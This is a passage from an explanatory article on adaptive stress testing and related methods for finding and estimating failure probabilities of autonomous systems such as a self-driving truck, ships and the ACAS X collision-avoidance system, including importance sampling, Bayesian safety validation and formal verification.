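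These are averages, whereas the method tries to find only the best path. But Warner and colleagues report that diffusion sampling consistently found the most likely failures. More training might have narrowed the gap. The average rose from −4,506 during training to −2,870 afterwards, and limits on total simulation time kept the training short.

The search had not reached the optimum. The truck collides when the errors are biased to the left, but the agent first added errors to the right, which Warner and colleagues consider unnecessary. An unnecessary error lowers the log-likelihood, so a search that had maximised the reward would have removed it. Using a neural network doesn't automatically avoid the unnecessary disturbances that appear in paths found by tree search with seeds.

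Most of the agent's 284 collisions also followed a similar pattern. The diffusion model's nine were more varied, so an engineer might learn as much from them as from the agent's. In five of the nine, the truck could still have avoided the crash by braking. The other four would have required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², which was more than its brakes could achieve.

The results depended strongly on the training settings. Warner and colleagues varied one setting at a time, with 300 runs each. For the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, they found:

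| Learning rate | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 3% | −1,885 |
| 0.0001 | 96% | −5,694 |
| 0.0003 | 96% | −5,360 |
| 0.001 | 3% | −1,186 |

A learning rate about three times too high reduced the share of collisions from 96% to 3%. A tester who chose that rate might conclude that the truck was fairly robust. However, the last column seems to cover only runs with a collision. If so, these few collisions were more likely on average than the diffusion model's. The setting that produces the most collisions isn't necessarily the best for a method that aims to find likely failures.

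A trained network can also be reused when the scenario changes, whereas a tree search would have to start again. When Warner and colleagues increased or decreased the truck's target cut-in distance by 5 m, the network caused a collision in all 100 runs of each version without further training. The change was small, though, and all training took place in a single scenario.

### Ships, learned controllers and language models

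Recent applications cover a wider range of systems. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists driving policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, electric ferries and planners built on language models. Some recent studies have also moved away from assigning an explicit probability to each disturbance.

In the ship simulation by Sitorus and colleagues, the agent steers two vessels that cross the path of the ship under test. For each vessel, it picks the next waypoint and how much of the route the change affects. The reward favours chances to intercept the ship and discourages abrupt changes of course. Each waypoint must bring the vessel closer to its destination. These rules make the traffic look plausible, but they don't measure how often real vessels would move this way.

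The failure event includes both collisions and long departures from the planned route, so a ship that stays safe by making a very wide detour can still fail the test.

The collision avoidance system in this study has a known weakness. It reacts only to the vessel it rates most dangerous, reducing throttle to half and turning to starboard by a fixed angle. Two vessels together can exploit this. An earlier version of the method controlled a single vessel and produced near misses but no collisions. Sitorus and colleagues report that the new version works in different encounters and against another version of the collision avoidance system. A planted weakness is a fair test of a search because the right answer is known, but success doesn't show that the search would find subtler faults in a mature system.

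In this field, "likelihood" sometimes refers to something other than a probability. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a related method in which a learned adversary drives one other car on a simulated two-lane highway. The adversary's "collision-likelihood" reward depends on the distance between the two cars. It also receives a bonus of 30 if the collision satisfies formal rules for a valid failure. These rules exclude some contrived crashes but don't rank the rest by probability.

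### Baselines, repeats and independence

Direct Monte Carlo simulation is a weak baseline because it ignores the miss distance that guides adaptive stress testing. A simple program that makes small random changes to the run with the smallest miss distance, and keeps those that reduce it, would use the same information. Moss and colleagues mention stronger alternatives, including *simulated annealing*, a randomised form of hill climbing, and *Bayesian optimization*, which builds a statistical model of the score to decide what to try next. They didn't test either. Without such comparisons, it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from treating the problem as a Markov decision process and how much from using the miss distance.

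Few of the experiments include repeats. Lee and colleagues searched from 100 different starts and reported standard errors for the returns. The flight-plan and truck studies seem to rely on one main search per method. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results with a different random seed, so a single success rate of 88% or 95% may not be typical.

The comparisons also come mostly from the method's developers. Kochenderfer, who helped to invent it, co-wrote the aircraft, flight-plan, crossing and truck studies. This is a reason to be cautious about choices that favour adaptive stress testing, such as the poor starting point for the cross-entropy method. It makes the unfavourable likelihoods in the truck study more credible, although Kochenderfer and his co-author Delecki also helped to develop the diffusion sampler. Outsiders would struggle to repeat three of the four studies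 because the software under test came from a government agency or a company.

Each of these studies uses its own simulator, failure event and reward, so their success rates can't be used to rank the search algorithms. In 2020, Moss and colleagues planned to add benchmark problems from the falsification literature to their software package. A benchmark for adaptive stress testing would also need problems whose most likely failure is known. For the drone in gusts, a direct calculation gives a best log-likelihood of −5.42 in metres, so a tester could measure how far each algorithm falls short of that value. None of the four studies includes such a problem.

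## What can be concluded from a failure that is found, or from none being found?

A successful search gives the tester a list of disturbances or seeds that leads to a failure. If the simulator is deterministic, the same list produces the same failure every time. The replay proves that this software can reach the failure event in this simulator. It doesn't matter how the search found the list, so a badly tuned agent or a flawed reward doesn't weaken the proof. Stronger claims need more to be correct:

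| Claim | What has to be correct |
|---|---|
| The software fails on this path in the simulator | only the definition of failure |
| The same disturbances would cause a failure in reality | also the simulator |
| This failure is likelier than another one | also the disturbance model |
| No other failure is likelier | also the search |

A gust of 3 m causes the drone to fail whatever the wind statistics are. But if real gusts have a standard deviation of 0.8 m instead of 1 m, the probability of such a strong first gust falls from 0.0027 to 0.00018, a factor of 15. Small errors multiply over the steps of a path, so a model that overstates the density by 20% at each of 50 steps overstates the path's likelihood by a factor of about 9,000.

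### Failures that the simulator exaggerates or hides

In some of the near mid-air collisions that Lee and colleagues found, one aircraft suddenly accelerates towards another just before they pass. These encounters are even rarer than the model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the traffic alerts that would warn the pilots.

The replay is still valid, but the likelihood is too high. The disturbance model came from radar data on the whole airspace, so it doesn't describe how pilots fly after a warning. To correct this, p(x | s) would have to depend on whether a warning has sounded. If warnings made the manoeuvre ten times less likely, the path's log-likelihood would fall by 2.3, which could change its rank among the failures.

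The error matters because a repair has drawbacks. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in such encounters, but it would then issue more alerts, and Lee and colleagues advise weighing that against how rare the encounters are. ACAS X owes part of its advantage over TCAS to alerting late. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, it alerted 121,267 times, compared with 252,656 for TCAS. A designer who trusted the inflated likelihood might give up some of that advantage to prevent a failure that hardly ever happens.

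Simplifications can also hide failures. The simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots followed every advisory, so the search could not find a collision caused by a bad altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored an advisory.

The system may have had no way to avoid a failure that the search finds. In one encounter with three aircraft, the middle one had to avoid traffic both above and below it, and Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether a satisfactory solution exists. Differential stress testing gives some evidence of whether a failure was avoidable. In one encounter where ACAS X failed, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS, the baseline, prevented the near collision by alerting both aircraft earlier. However, once the two systems give different instructions, the same seeds can produce different disturbances in the two simulators, so TCAS may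 have faced a slightly easier encounter.

An engineer also needs to know whether a failure depends on one exact sequence of disturbances. Warner and colleagues examined this for the self-driving truck by applying *principal component analysis*, which finds the main patterns of variation in a large set of data, to 300 collisions. They grouped the patterns into three clusters and reconstructed a typical sequence of sensor errors for each. These sequences caused collisions in the original scenario and in similar ones, so the weakness does not depend on one exact sequence. But they did all of this in simulation, and they state that they did not explore the gap between the simulator and reality.

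In their 2023 work on Bayesian safety validation, Moss and colleagues suggest checking a simulator of aircraft landings by flying a representative set of conditions that are safe to fly and comparing the system's real outputs with the simulated ones. The most dangerous conditions, which a search for failures tends to reach, would remain unchecked.

### What it means to find nothing

When a search finds no failure, either no failure is reachable from that starting state or the search missed one, and the output looks the same in both cases.

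According to Corso and colleagues, confidence in a system grows with further sampling if no failure appears. With random tests, a tester can calculate by how much. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that starts from the assumption that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n tests with n_f failures, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{n_f + 1}{n + 2}.$$

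With no tests, this gives 1/2. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it gives about 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that each has the same probability of failure. A guided search violates both assumptions because it chooses its next run based on earlier ones. So a tester can't enter 2,000 guided runs into the formula as though they were 2,000 random tests.

A tree search includes some random tests, because every run that starts with a new seed is random throughout. With the settings used for two aircraft, the first 2,000 runs include about 320 of these. If none of them fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability from that starting point is below about 0.9%. If 2,000 purely random runs produced no failure, the limit would be 0.15%. Unguided simulation therefore gives a tighter upper bound on the failure probability for the same number of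 runs.

Guided runs that find no failure are also evidence that none is reachable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds a failure when one is reachable. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure is reachable. If the search would find a reachable failure 80% of the time, finding none lowers the tester's estimate to 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to 44%. Testers could estimate the detection rate by planting known faults in the software, although real faults may be harder to find.

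### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can establish that no failure exists. Sitorus and colleagues write that testing checks a system's behaviour for selected inputs and parameters, while verification proves a property for all of them.

The drone is simple enough for such a proof. Suppose no gust is stronger than 1.4 m. The drone starts at an offset of 0. If its offset is at most 2.8 m, the controller halves it to at most 1.4 m, and the next gust adds at most 1.4 m. The offset therefore never exceeds 2.8 m, however long the drone flies, so a failure at 3 m is impossible. A search could not prove this, no matter how long it ran.

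However, the proof depends on its assumptions about the gusts and the controller. If gusts follow a bell curve, they have no upper limit, so a failure is always possible. If the real controller cancels less of the offset than the equation says, the proof does not apply to the real drone.

Proofs are much harder for large systems. Lee and colleagues cite three formal verification studies of ACAS X as examples of work that relies on simplifying assumptions, uses simplified models or examines only parts of a system. A theorem prover, a program that searches for such proofs, may also fail to find a proof of a property that holds, so a failed proof attempt is as ambiguous as a search that finds no failures.

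### Three objections

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) class adaptive stress testing as a falsification method and criticise such methods for tending to converge on a single failure. An engineer could fix that failure and remain unaware of the others. The criticism is somewhat more credible because Kochenderfer helped invent adaptive stress testing.

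Testers can reduce the problem by searching from many starting positions, saving several paths from each search, or rewarding failures that differ from those already found. Warner and colleagues mention such a dissimilarity term as a possible addition to the reward. Adding it changes what the search maximises, and the tester must decide how much likelihood to give up for variety. These methods don't remove the problem, because the objective is still to find one best path.

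The second objection, that the result depends on an assumed distribution, is true but applies equally to every method that ranks failures or estimates their probability. Moss and colleagues stress that both their most likely failure and their failure probability depend largely on their model of operating conditions, and they recommend learning that model from flight data. A tester can repeat the ranking under several plausible disturbance models. If the same failure comes first under all of them, the exact choice of model matters less. Rescoring the saved paths takes little compute when the disturbances are known, but a different model could favour a path that the first search never tried, so a new search may be necessary.

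The third objection is that adaptive stress testing does not measure overall risk, since even the exact density of the best path puts no upper limit on the total probability of failure. Its defenders can reply that it was designed to produce examples of failure. A tester who needs the total probability has to use another method.

### How to estimate the probability of failure

*Importance sampling* draws disturbances from a distribution q, called the *proposal*, under which failures are common. It then corrects for having done so. If τ_i is the path of run i, the estimate from N runs is

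$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

A failing path that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under the disturbance model counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the drone flies for only one step and the tester draws gusts from a bell curve centred on 3 m instead of 0. Half of the runs have a gust of at least 3 m and fail. The weights of these failing runs average 0.0027, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0027 = 0.00135, which is the correct probability of such a gust.

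But the drone also fails at −3 m, and the proposal produces an equally strong gust in the other direction only about once in a billion runs. In practice, the estimate misses half of the failure probability, and repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer. Delecki and colleagues observed this with a pendulum that could fall to either side. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates varied little between repeats but were on average 54% too low.

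Their own method uses a neural network that reads the current state and outputs a bell curve for the next disturbance. It can therefore push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program runs the simulator with disturbances drawn from the network's bell curves.
2. It gives each run a weight, p/q multiplied by a score that rises smoothly from nearly 0 for a safe run to nearly 1 for a clear failure. Near misses thus keep some weight while failures are still scarce.
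3. It maintains a fixed number of runs and compares each with a new one. It always accepts the new run if its weight is higher, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two weights.
4. It adjusts the network to make the retained runs more probable.

The final estimate uses every run, weighted by p/q for the version of the network that produced it. Delecki and colleagues compared methods on four simulated systems, with ten repeats of 50,000 runs each. The last three columns show the average size of the error relative to the true probability.

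| System | Failure probability | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Direct simulation did badly because 50,000 runs contain only about one to three failures at these probabilities. The "true" values are estimates from 10 million random runs. For the pendulum, those runs would contain about 196 failures, so the "true" value is uncertain by about 7%. The new method's 6% error is therefore about as small as this experiment could measure.

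This accuracy requires more access to the simulator than a tree search over seeds does. The program can't shift seeds towards failures, so it has to set disturbances directly and calculate their density. The program also needs many runs. The truck simulations took 26 hours for 2,000 runs, and at that speed 50,000 runs would take about 27 days on the same equipment.

### Estimates from fewer tests

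Bayesian safety validation needs far fewer tests, but it works best when a few numbers describe each test. Moss and colleagues applied it to a neural network that detects runways in camera images. Each test had two inputs, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. A flight simulator produced the image, and the test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

The method fits a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts from past tests whether a new one would fail. In each round, the program adds three tests: one where the surrogate is uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one drawn from the predicted failure region. It then refits the surrogate. Finally, it lays a grid of 500 × 500 points over the inputs and divides the total density of the points where the surrogate predicts failure by the total density of all points.

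After 999 tests, 571 of which were failures, the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. At that rate, 999 random tests would have produced about six failures. The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, but on three artificial problems with known answers the errors were between 0.1% and 0.7%.

The estimate depends on how accurate the surrogate is. When Moss and colleagues allowed only 90 tests on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, the error was 3.6% with all three kinds of test, but 94% when the program tested only along predicted boundaries. The grid also becomes too large to manage as inputs are added. Three inputs would need 125 million points at the same spacing, and a run at the pedestrian crossing tested by Delecki and colleagues has up to 500 inputs. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for problems with more inputs, but the surrogate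 would still have to predict where failures lie from a limited number of tests.

### Newer methods

Some recent work tries to show the range of failures rather than calculate their total probability. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to sample failures of a car at a four-way intersection, with errors in the measured position and velocity of another vehicle. These samples can reveal several ways of failing, but they don't by themselves show how often the car fails, because a system that fails once in a hundred runs and one that fails once in a million could have the same distribution of failures.

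*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) evaluates samplers by three measures. Failure rate is the share of generated runs that end in a collision. Density measures how well the runs match the most common kinds of failure, and coverage measures how much of the full variety they include. An agent that repeats one collision could have a failure rate of 100% and very poor coverage. But a tester needs a reference set of true failures to calculate density and coverage, and that set is hard to collect for a system that rarely fails.

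Another approach adds a guarantee to the probability estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that limits the error at a stated level of confidence after a finite number of runs. It discusses concentration inequalities, formulas that limit how far an average is likely to be from its true value. With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the best known, a tester who wants an error of at most ε with 95% confidence needs

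$$N \geq \frac{B^2 \ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, where B is the largest weight a failing run can have.

For the one-step drone, suppose the tester wants to estimate the probability of a gust of at least 3 m in one direction, 0.00135, to within 10%. With the proposal centred on 3 m, no such gust has a weight above 0.011, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 12,500 runs are enough. With direct simulation, every failure has a weight of 1, and the inequality gives about 100 million runs. The inequality is very loose for rare events, so direct simulation would usually reach that accuracy with far fewer runs, but without this guarantee. The tester must also prove an upper limit on the weights, which is difficult when a black box determines which paths fail.

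### Reports to developers and certification

Lee and colleagues worked in the ACAS X validation team while the system was still under development. They tested several prototypes, grouped the near collisions by hand and reported the groups to the developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess the remaining risk. The ACAS X and TCAS teams were already working on one of the reported problems, conflicting coordination messages among three aircraft. Lee and colleagues also judged whether each kind of encounter was realistic, which provided a check on the disturbance model. For example, they examined the 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and concluded that all of them were operationally rare.

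RTCA, an American organisation that sets aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Lee and colleagues write that their results contributed to the certification case that led to this decision, but they don't say how much weight the results carried. The safety figures they reproduce came from separate studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which measured how often ACAS X failed in up to 75 million simulated encounters. The stress tests helped to explain the failures that remained.

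Moss and colleagues reported in 2023 that Bayesian safety validation was supplementing the Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for the machine learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside the established procedures for airborne software. Two of the four authors worked for Xwing, which funded the research.
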